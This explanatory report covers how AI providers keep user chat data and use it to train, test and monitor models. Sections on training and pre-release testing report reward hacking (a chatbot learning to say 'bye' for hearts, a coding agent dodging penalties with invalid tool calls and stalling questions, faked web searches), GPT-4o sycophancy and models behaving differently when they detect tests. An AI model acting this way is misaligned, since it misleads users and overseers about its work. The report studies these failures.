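# How user interaction data is used to improve AI models and their safety, and what is lost when it is not kept

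## What AI providers record, how long they keep it and what zero retention means

Interaction data consists of the prompts people write to an AI model, the model's outputs, people's reactions to those outputs, and the account and timing details attached to each exchange. Providers such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) necessarily receive most of this data because the models run on their servers. Depending on its policy and the customer's contract, a provider may delete an exchange as soon as the model has answered, or keep it. It can use the exchanges it keeps to train later models, test new ones before release, study how people come to harm, or catch those who use the model for crime.

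Many customers would prefer that providers delete their data. Hospitals, banks and law firms, for example, handle records they may have no right to leave with a supplier. Providers offer these customers zero data retention (ZDR), a contractual promise not to store prompts or outputs once the model has processed a request. The promise has exceptions, and since June 2026 Anthropic has by default not offered ZDR for its most capable models, requiring 30 days of retention instead.

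### The records one request can leave

When someone attaches a PDF of a lease to a chat and asks whether the landlord may keep the deposit, the provider receives the question, the file and metadata, which is data about the exchange rather than its content. For paying developers, the May 2024 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* listed the usual metadata: the number of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) in the prompt and the answer, safety-filter triggers, crash reports, device identifiers and IP addresses. A consumer app can collect much more. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists location, the address and content of the web page a user is asking about and, from the mobile apps, call and message logs, contacts and whatever is on the screen.

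A safety classifier then usually checks the prompt, and often the answer too. The classifier is a model that scores text or images for signs of harm and may block them or flag them for review. Providers use classifiers because the main model sometimes answers dangerous requests it was trained to refuse, especially when the prompt is a jailbreak, meaning one written to get such an answer.

A misuse classifier's recall is the share of real misuse cases that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged cases that really are misuse. The other flagged cases are false positives, harmless requests that the classifier took for harmful ones. When misuse is rare, even a good classifier can have very low precision. In a hypothetical case, one request in 10,000 is misuse, and the classifier catches 90 percent of the misuse but wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless requests. Out of a million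 requests, it flags 90 of the 100 bad ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so its recall is 90 percent and its precision is under 1 percent. A person or another system then has to tell the 90 from the 9,999, and generally needs the text to do so. This is one reason providers keep flagged exchanges longer than ordinary ones.

The lease question may be the fourth turn of a longer conversation. A session is one conversation, or one run of an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps with the help of tools), and the model can see all of it at once. To avoid recomputing earlier turns, providers cache the model's intermediate calculations. OpenAI may hold these, encrypted, for up to 24 hours on the machines that run the model. They are arrays of numbers rather than readable text, but they derive from the user's words.

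After ChatGPT answers, it saves the exchange in the user's history. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, it can also save an uploaded file, such as a PDF, to a separate library, and deleting the chat does not delete the file.

When a user clicks a thumbs-down button, the provider creates a further record with its own retention period. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives a period of five years for feedback and the data associated with it (a 2024 version of Anthropic's terms gave ten). If users of Google's Gemini apps switch off the setting that saves their activity, Google holds their chats for only 72 hours. But when such a user submits feedback, Google also collects the last 24 hours of their chats as context, including any files in them, and may keep what its reviewers have looked at for up to three years.

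When a user deletes a conversation, it disappears from the screen at once, and both OpenAI and Anthropic give themselves 30 days to remove it from their back-end systems. OpenAI exempts chats that it has already de-identified and separated from the account. If the user had allowed training, Anthropic leaves the deleted chat out of future training but does not remove it from training runs already in progress or from finished models. If a classifier had flagged the conversation as a violation of the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's score for up to seven, so it can hold the score for five years after deleting the text. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the same two periods for business customers.

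### Four separate promises

Contracts for AI services contain at least four separate privacy promises: the provider does not store the exchange, does not train models on it, does not let staff read it, and does not link it to other requests. A provider that stores nothing largely keeps the other three promises too, because nobody can later train on, read or compare text that no longer exists. But a provider can keep any of the other three and still store the exchange.

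A provider can promise not to train on a conversation and still keep a copy of it. ChatGPT's temporary chats are probably the most familiar example. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the company does not use a chat to improve its models while it stays temporary, but may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Google's *Abuse monitoring* policy sets similar terms for developers who use Gemini through its application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to a model without a chat window. Google keeps their prompts and outputs for 55 days and does not train on them, except that it may use them to train the models that enforce its policies.

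Providers also commonly store data without reading it. Where Anthropic requires 30 days of retention, no employee can read the stored conversations by default, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled path, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, makes the distinction between storage and review a setting on Bedrock, its service for renting models from many developers. AWS's *Data retention* page defines one mode in which AWS stores nothing, another in which it may store data for abuse prevention, and a third in which its own staff may also review what it stores. The model's developer does not receive the content in any of these modes. Customers on cloud platforms therefore have to ask both whether their data is kept and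 which company keeps it.

Human reviewers read a subset of chats from Google's consumer Gemini service, and Google disconnects those chats from the user's account before sending them to outside contractors. This only partly protects users' identities, because people put their names and addresses into prompts. Because reviewed chats are no longer linked to an account, users cannot delete them by deleting their activity, and Google keeps them for up to three years.

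The kind of linking that matters most for catching misuse is cross-request monitoring, which looks for misuse across many requests or sessions from one user or group. A provider that discards each exchange has no stored text to compare. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the company's existing safety systems that are compatible with zero data retention as evaluating each interaction individually. To reduce this limitation, OpenAI introduced Private Safety Processing, which automatically monitors across requests while hiding the content from the company's staff.

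Some zero data retention (ZDR) labels now cover services that keep logs. Google may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days, and analyse usage patterns in them, for models it designates "Google Frontier Models". So far the only one is a version of Gemini 4 with looser cybersecurity limits. For customers with a negotiated cloud contract, Google calls this logging "ZDR-aligned" on the grounds that the logs stay inside the customer's own cloud environment and Google's staff do not review them. That may well satisfy a hospital's lawyers, but a customer who took "zero data retention" to mean that no log exists would be wrong.

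### Terms in force in late 2026

The periods below are defaults. Every provider reserves the right to keep data longer where the law requires it, and most also do so to investigate abuse.

| Service | Ordinary prompts and outputs | Flagged, reviewed or rated content | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Consumer accounts** | | | |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | Longer where security or law requires | Undated |
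| Claude Free, Pro and Max (Anthropic) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years in training systems, de-identified, if the user allows training | Flagged text 2 years, scores 7 years, feedback 5 years | Undated; 5-year term announced August 2025 |
| Gemini apps (Google) | 18 months unless the user changes it; 72 hours with activity saving off | Chats read by reviewers: up to 3 years | March and May 2026 |
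| **Business accounts** | | | |
| ChatGPT workspaces (OpenAI) | Until the user or the workspace's policy removes them, then up to 30 days | Longer where security or law requires | Undated |
| Claude for Work and Enterprise (Anthropic) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Flagged text 2 years, scores 7 years, feedback 5 years | Undated |
| **Programming interfaces** | | | |
| OpenAI API (OpenAI) | Abuse log up to 30 days | Longer where law or protection from harm requires | September 2026 or later |
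| Claude API (Anthropic) | Up to 30 days | Flagged text 2 years, scores 7 years, feedback 5 years | Undated |
| Gemini API (Google) | 55 days | Staff may read flagged content | April 2026 |
| Google Cloud, most Gemini models (Google) | No abuse log unless a classifier raises suspicion | Up to 90 days | Undated |

The 30-day abuse log is the closest the industry has to a standard. OpenAI's log contains prompts, responses and classifier outputs. The company creates it by default for nearly all API use, with a few exceptions such as speech transcription and its standalone moderation tool. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes conversation content as "not retained by default" except for its most capable models. But according to its privacy pages, the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. For a customer without a ZDR agreement, 30 days is the safer assumption.

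Microsoft handles data differently on Foundry, where it hosts models from OpenAI and other developers on its own cloud. An automated review checks prompts and outputs without storing them. Microsoft may select a sample for closer inspection only if this review finds signs of abuse, and its employees can read only exchanges that the system has flagged or that belong to a suspicious pattern. The terms, last revised in October 2025, do not specify how long the sample is stored.

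Providers' training policies differ for businesses and consumers. Since March 2023, OpenAI has trained on API data only if the customer opts in, and it applies the same default to its other business products. Consumers can choose in their settings whether OpenAI trains on their chats. Anthropic was unusual among consumer services in training on chats only if the user had switched training on, but it reversed that default in August 2025. Wheeler (2025) recorded the change in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks revisions to the terms of online services. Existing users had until October 8, 2025 to choose, and after that they had to make a selection to keep using Claude. The training setting now also determines how long Anthropic keeps chats. In the same announcement, Anthropic (2025) extended retention to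 five years for new or resumed chats if the user allows training, and kept the 30-day deletion schedule for users who refuse.

### What zero data retention covers and leaves out

Anthropic defines zero data retention (ZDR) as not storing prompts or responses "at rest" after it has returned the answer. "At rest" means on a disk or other lasting storage, as opposed to the working memory used to run the model. OpenAI's definition is essentially the same. With both companies, a business has to apply for ZDR and be approved. Consumer plans do not qualify, and neither do most of the chat products that Anthropic sells to companies, so in practice ZDR is for software that calls the API.

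Even where zero data retention (ZDR) applies, it does not cover features that have to store data. Anthropic keeps batch jobs, which customers submit for it to run later, for 29 days. It keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they reach an expiry date the customer has set. The containers in which Claude runs code can hold data for up to 30 days. Both companies also exclude their hosted agent services, which keep the record of a session until someone deletes it. A customer can instead run the agent on its own machines and send the history with every request. Anthropic lets ZDR customers use these features but treats each use as a decision to step outside the agreement for that data. A developer who adds a file upload to an otherwise compliant product could therefore give up zero retention for those files without seeing an error message. Under Anthropic's separate arrangement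 for American health data, by contrast, the API rejects most requests that include an ineligible feature.

A model provider's promise of zero retention also doesn't cover third parties. When a model fetches a web page, the site's owner may log the request. When it calls an external tool, for instance through the Model Context Protocol (MCP, a common standard for connecting models to other software), the tool's operator applies its own retention policy. The application between the user and the model may also keep records. *Zero Data Retention in LLM-based Enterprise AI Assistants* (Shrivastava and Gupta, 2025) describes how this works in Agentforce, Salesforce's business assistant. The outside model provider agrees to delete everything once it has answered, but Salesforce can log the original prompt, the output, a toxicity score and the user's feedback in the customer's own database. This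 record may be fuller than any model provider would have kept, even when the customer advertises zero retention to its employees.

Providers also make exceptions for law and safety. A legal duty to preserve data overrides the deletion schedule, as when a court ordered OpenAI to keep its consumer customers' chats. OpenAI also scans image and file inputs for child sexual abuse material on arrival. It keeps any image that its classifier flags for manual review, regardless of the customer's contract, because American law requires it to report apparent cases. Anthropic's exception is much broader. If its automated systems flag a session, it may retain the inputs and outputs for up to two years, even under ZDR. Classifiers can have low precision, so some of what Anthropic keeps under this exception is probably harmless.

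OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models, with written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store and read whatever its classifiers flag. Anthropic excludes whole models, which it calls covered models. According to its *Covered Models* page, however, eligible businesses can get temporary ZDR on some of them until Anthropic introduces Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a monitoring system that can keep the records in the customer's own cloud account.

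Providers keep metadata in every case. Even under ZDR, a provider knows which account sent a request, when it was sent, and how long the prompt and answer were, because it has to bill for them. Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers under these agreements. It can therefore count how often an account has triggered a classifier over several months, but it cannot check whether the classifier was right if it has not kept the text.

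## Training models on what users say and do

Providers train mainly on consumer chats, because most business terms rule out training unless the customer opts in. These chats give a provider prompts, which show what people actually ask for, and reactions, such as a thumbs-down, a complaint in the next message or a programmer keeping a suggested line of code. Prompts proved useful as early as 2022, when OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly on prompts that customers had typed into its API's web interface. Paid labellers wrote and ranked the answers. Reactions are free to collect but harder to use, because people react to many things besides the quality of an answer, and a model can learn to win good reactions without giving better answers.

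### From a log to a changed model

One of the fullest public accounts of the process comes from Meta, the owner of Instagram and WhatsApp. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how, from July 2024 to April 2025, the company repeatedly retrained the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on its apps.

Meta first discards most of the log. Rules and classifiers search the conversations for identifying details and unsafe content, to keep both away from annotators and out of the training set, since a model can memorize training text and later repeat it. Another program then converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and drops prompts whose numbers are very close to those of another prompt. Finally, Meta adjusts the sample so that at least 10 percent of it is opening turns and no single character supplies more than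 3 percent.

Developers next turn behaviour into a number. Meta tried five signals: a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a written comment, and another message from the user within ten minutes. For each signal, it trained a small model to predict, from the conversation so far and the latest answer, whether the user would react that way. Such a model is called a reward model because it predicts how good an answer is, and developers use its score to train another model. They need the prediction because most answers get no reaction, and because the chat model writes new answers during training that no user has seen.

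Paid raters can compare two answers to the same prompt. Developers then fit the reward model $r$ so that, for a prompt $x$ and answers $a$ and $b$,

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Users normally see only one answer, so their reactions give the developer a yes-or-no label for that answer rather than a comparison between two. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, took a public set of paired answers, threw away one answer from each pair and trained a reward model on the rest. Its accuracy at picking the better of two answers was only about 3 percent lower than that of a model trained on the full pairs.

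In the last step, reinforcement learning, the chat model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward models score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers want several qualities at once, so they usually combine reward models in a weighted sum:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)$$

Here $y$ is the answer, each $r_i$ is a reward model (for example, for helpfulness, safety or user reactions) and each $w_i$ is a weight that the developer chooses. Developers often also subtract a penalty that grows as the model being trained moves away from its starting point, because a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to the ones it learned from.

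Meta's main reward for its AI characters came from paid annotators, because the user signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. Meta used only two of the five signals, continuing the chat and the thumbs-up, and only to help choose which model-written answers to use as training examples.

### Optimizing for approval

Han and colleagues, also at Meta, tested giving user reactions a larger role, using the company's general chatbot, Meta AI. Users can press on an answer and leave a heart, which Meta calls a "Love" reaction, and they do this for about 0.1 percent of answers. The researchers chose hearts because they are easy to interpret and correlate with users returning. New users whose share of hearted answers was 10 percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5 percent higher.

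They built a training set of a million answers, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation, and oversampled answers with hearts so that they made up 10 percent of the set. Every answer without a heart counted as a negative example, although most of these were probably fine. Even so, the resulting reward model ranks an answer with a heart above one without 85 percent of the time. The researchers also used it to score answers from ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to win hearts. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta had tried those versions on users. So the reward model is useful for forecasting how users will react to a new version, even if nobody uses it for training.

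The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, using reward models built from paid annotators' judgments. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive one. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so the weights determined how much each of the three training tasks counted, and no answer received a blended score. Meta then ran an A/B test that randomly assigned users to one of the versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

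| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per 100,000 answers | about 100 | about 110 | about 128 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score before release | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent rise is solid, though it amounts to only 28 extra hearts per 100,000 answers. The 9.7 percent rise is much less certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from under 1 percent to about 19 percent. The true interval is probably wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may send dozens.

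The "bye" row shows reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. The aggressive version therefore learned to say goodbye. When one user typed gibberish, it wished them a fantastic day and said goodbye, turn after turn. The moderate version didn't get stuck like this, but it still said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

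Training on hearts seems to have made the model's tone warmer and changed little else. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it gave low scores to some appropriate refusals because people rarely leave a heart on a refusal. The researchers tried filtering such cases out of its training data, but this helped little, so they relied on the separate safety reward instead.

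OpenAI had a more serious failure of this kind on April 25, 2025, when it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This can happen when rewards are combined in a weighted sum, because a new term reduces the influence of the existing ones even if their weights stay the same.

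OpenAI said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The same update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past chats, and OpenAI thought memory had made the sycophancy worse in some cases. The user ratings probably contributed, but neither statement separates their effect from that of the other changes.

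I find the release decision at least as instructive as the training.

 

OpenAI's standard tests before launch had looked good, and in a small A/B test users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. A test that measures approval is badly suited to catching a model that has become too good at winning it. User data did help after the launch, when two days of monitoring, which included user feedback, made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

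Meta had a milder setback with its AI characters. During development of the twelfth version, the reward model scored the new answers above the old ones in 70.7 percent of comparisons on user traffic, but in only 43.7 percent on conversations with internal testers. When Meta released that version, users who chatted with the characters did so 2.9 percent less. Meta now treats a win rate above 65 percent in such comparisons as a warning. Seven of the eight versions it released raised engagement, with active users chatting up to 19.4 percent more. But new features such as image generation account for part of the gains, and a model that made people dependent on it would also raise engagement.

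### Learning from complaints and corrections

Developers can learn what was wrong with an answer from a user's follow-up message, but not from a thumbs-down. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) sorted the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. The users had agreed to share their conversations in return for free access. In about 27 percent of the messages, users retried an earlier request and added feedback. Only 1.25 percent of the messages were praise.

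The researchers had a small Llama model rewrite each unsatisfactory answer in light of the complaint, then trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original. For comparison, they trained another copy on answers written without the complaint or the first answer. An AI judge compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones on conversations held back from training. Before this training, the model won 32.5 percent of the time. The copy trained without complaints won 46.3 percent, and the copy trained with them won 52.0 percent. The complaints helped, but the copy trained without them achieved about 70 percent of the same improvement from real prompts and ordinary training.

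In a second experiment, the researchers summarized each user's past chats into a short profile and had a reward model score answers against it. The resulting model won 61.0 percent of comparisons on personalization, compared with 52.7 percent for one trained with a generic reward. The profiles did not improve performance on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts scored without regard to who is asking, where the two models scored 64.3 and 64.4.

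Quality filtering mattered more than the details of either method. When the researchers trained on the complaint-based rewrites without filtering out bad ones, the gain in the user-based test fell from 23.4 points to 2.5.

Others have found that using complaints in training can make a model worse. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that had drawn complaints, with and without access to the complaint, and trained two smaller models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the results. With WildChat data, access to the complaints raised Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, from 6.38 to 6.86. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users, it lowered Vicuna's score from 27.97 to 23.38 and Mistral's from 51.66 to 31.80. One explanation the researchers suggest is that WildBench requests already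 state what the user wants, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows them less closely.

They also found that the prompts that came before praise were slightly more toxic than average, and that some users praised a model for answering a jailbreak, to encourage it to go further. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would be rewarding some answers to jailbreaks.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip the rewriting. Their method computes the probability of each token in the model's original answer twice, once as normal and once with the user's follow-up message $o$ included in the prompt. The difference is the training signal for token $y_i$:

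$$A_i = \log \pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i}) - \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's probability and $y_{<i}$ is the answer up to that point. Suppose a user asks for a plain yes or no, gets a full sentence and objects. The extra words become less probable when the objection is included in the model's input, so $A_i$ is negative for them and training makes the model less likely to produce them. If the user just changes the subject, $A_i$ stays near zero and the model hardly changes.

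Qwen3-8B improved on all five benchmark measures, by 0.8 to 2.6 points, after training on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for signs of feedback. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on one test of general helpfulness but lost 1.2 on hard maths and coding prompts. When Qwen3-8B was trained on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations instead, its gains were smaller and it lost 0.6 points on the hard prompts. These effects are modest, but the method avoids copying mistakes in the old answers. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers, some of which came from the much older GPT-3.5, cut its score on the helpfulness test from 37.9 to 18.9.

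AI judges scored many of these experiments and may undervalue what users contribute. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked models to revise answers from real conversations, once with the user's complaint and once without it. The larger model fixed the problem in 89 percent of cases with the complaint and 70 percent without it, while the smaller model fixed it in 53 percent and 26 percent. A strong AI judge then compared the two revisions in cases where only the one made with the complaint had fixed the problem. It picked the corrected revision 34 percent of the time for the larger model and 54 percent for the smaller.

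These results call for caution, partly because another AI model judged whether each revision had fixed the problem, and it agreed only weakly with human annotators on real conversations. It agreed well with them on answers that the researchers had deliberately corrupted, and complaints helped there too. More importantly, the study revised individual answers and did not train a model on them. It shows that complaints contain information that models lack, but not that training on complaints improves models. Fewer than half of the complaints applied to other people asking the same question. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has not found a fault that the model should correct for everyone.

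### Learning from accepted code

Coding assistants get a cleaner signal, because a programmer either keeps the suggested code or doesn't. In the code editor Cursor, the Tab feature predicts the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The company trains Tab on accepted and rejected suggestions (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*).

Suppose the company wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance, $p$, is at least 25 percent. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. The expected reward for showing a suggestion is then

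$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 25 percent. The real reward is more complicated, since it also takes account of things like the size of the edit, but it works on the same principle.

The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but were interrupted less often. Paid raters would struggle to teach a model when to make suggestions, because they can judge whether an edit is correct but not whether the programmer wanted to see it at that moment.

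The mathematics of this kind of training assumes that users are reacting to the current model's behaviour, so after each update the company had to release the new version and collect reactions again, which took one and a half to two hours. It later applied a similar approach to Composer, its coding agent, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports an A/B test in which the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

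Composer also found ways to game its reward. The company had been discarding examples in which the agent made an invalid tool call, so the agent learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The company fixed both problems by changing how it computed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is more likely to be noticed in live use, since real users are trying to get something done. That is plausible for code that doesn't work, but much less so for flattery, which users may well enjoy.

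Meta also found that recent data works better. It trained two copies of the same model for its AI characters, one on prompts sent to the latest version and one on prompts sent to earlier versions. The copy trained on recent prompts had 10.6 percent higher engagement among active users. For this kind of training, a provider may get much of the benefit from data it keeps for hours or weeks, whereas personal profiles depend on a long history.

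### What can replace user data

Paid raters can replace many user reactions, and Meta preferred them as its main source of reward. Raters follow guidelines, can compare two answers to the same prompt and have no reason to reward a model for breaking its rules. But they need something to rate, and much of what Meta gave them came from real traffic. Their judgments also go out of date quickly. A reward model that Meta trained on ratings up to September 2024 picked the preferred answer in 57.5 percent of comparisons from that December, where guessing would give 50 percent. When the training included ratings up to December, the figure was 74.2 percent.

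Training on real prompts can help a model even without a new reward signal, at least on similar prompts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) tested this with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The study trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, with 0, 30 or 70 percent of the training data taken from the Arena. On 500 difficult Arena prompts, the copies won 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 percent of comparisons with a standard Llama model. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent, so the improvement did not extend to general knowledge.

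Some of that gain comes from familiarity with the prompts, because visitors repeat themselves. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January. On a public leaderboard, this gives an unfair advantage to companies with more of the data. But familiarity is much of what a provider wants if its own users will ask similar things next month. To get it, the provider would have to train on its own traffic, since Arena visitors are disproportionately developers and ask a lot of puzzles.

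Developers can do much of the training without users when a computer can check the answers. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, the model has to rebuild it, and the program's existing tests determine the reward. Reward hacking still occurred, and Cursor says it can result from creating synthetic tasks on this scale. Simulated users can also help. Jin and colleagues took maths solutions in which human annotators had marked the errors, and generated user messages that pointed to the faulty step without correcting it. Training on these messages raised a model's average score on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8 percent.

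AI feedback is the cheapest general substitute for user data. GitHub, which makes the coding assistant Copilot, uses language models to filter out ambiguous training examples and larger models to generate synthetic ones. It still runs A/B tests with users before releasing a model. In the WildBench experiments by Liu and colleagues, training on a stronger model's new answers to randomly chosen prompts worked better than training on answers rewritten to address users' complaints.

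AI feedback is limited because a model tends to miss the same errors when judging text as when writing it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this by having a model judge pairs of revisions, only one of which fixed the error. The model chose correctly 87.7 percent of the time on problems it could solve without a user's help, but 72.2 percent of the time on problems it could solve only with that help. AI feedback is therefore less reliable on the problems where a user's correction would be most useful.

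For maths, factual knowledge and much of programming, user reactions currently seem to teach a model little that it could not learn from checkable tasks and stronger models. They add more on matters that only the user can judge, such as tone, personal preferences and when to interrupt. Real conversations also expose failures that developers did not think to test for. Meta found in its traffic that its characters were answering Hindi speakers in English. It built training data around those failures, and the failure rate on a deliberately hard test set fell from 75 percent to 1.5 percent.

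## Testing new models on real conversations before release

Before releasing a model, a company tests it on prompts written by staff or other models, and on past conversations that an earlier model handled badly. These tests help show what a model does under pressure, but they are poor at forecasting how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for making that forecast, called deployment simulation. It replays recent stored conversations, using the unreleased model to generate new answers, and counts the bad ones.

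### Where ordinary tests fall short

Test writers can only cover the failures they have thought of. GPT-5.1, which came to ChatGPT in November 2025, tended to use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI was not yet tracking this behavior, which it calls "calculator hacking" and regards as a form of reward hacking.

Test prompts are also unrepresentative, usually because developers deliberately choose hard ones. This can mislead them even about whether a new model is better than the last. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's paper on the method, compares results on the company's "challenging prompts" with real use. On the challenging prompts about violent crime, the share of unsafe answers rose from 2.1 percent for GPT-5.2 to 2.9 percent for GPT-5.4, but in real use it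 fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 answers.

Finally, models often recognize a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it correctly labelled at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts in each of six groups of tests, and mislabelled only 5.4 percent of real conversations as tests. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

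Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the change can be for the worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of whether an agent respects warnings and in comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's actual purpose raised its score, and giving it a wrong purpose lowered it. This test therefore made the models look less safe than they were, and a test with a more obvious purpose could easily have the opposite effect.

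The problem persists in newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. At the highest reasoning setting, the model's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in about half of Apollo's samples. Partly for that reason, Apollo did not treat the low rate of misbehaviour it saw as substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

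### How a replay works

OpenAI randomly samples user messages from recent conversations with its current model, so common and unusual requests appear in roughly the proportions in which people make them. Suppose one of these messages is the second question in a chat about getting back a rental deposit. OpenAI automatically removes account identifiers and identifying details, and deletes everything after that question, including the old model's answer. The unreleased model then writes the next answer.

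An automated audit next searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and OpenAI adds anything important to its list. It then fixes the instructions for a grader, another model that labels each new answer for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. If the grader flags $K$ of $N$ answers for one kind, the forecast is

$$\hat r(X \to Y) = \frac{K}{N}$$

where $X$ is the new model and $Y$ is the model whose conversations OpenAI replayed. (The researchers also make a small adjustment so that a count of zero does not give a forecast of exactly zero.)

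After release, OpenAI runs the same grader on real conversations with $X$ to get the actual rate, $r$. It measures the error as a factor:

$$\text{error} = \max\left(\frac{\hat r}{r}, \frac{r}{\hat r}\right)$$

A forecast of either twice or half the real rate has an error of 2. Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but neither count includes misbehaviour that the grader cannot recognize.

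Williams and colleagues tried this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. The researchers left out temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so the results may not hold for those.

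### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. By then the model was in use, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The revised forecasts were therefore blind, though OpenAI did not make them entirely in advance. Some of them came very close and others missed badly:

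| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
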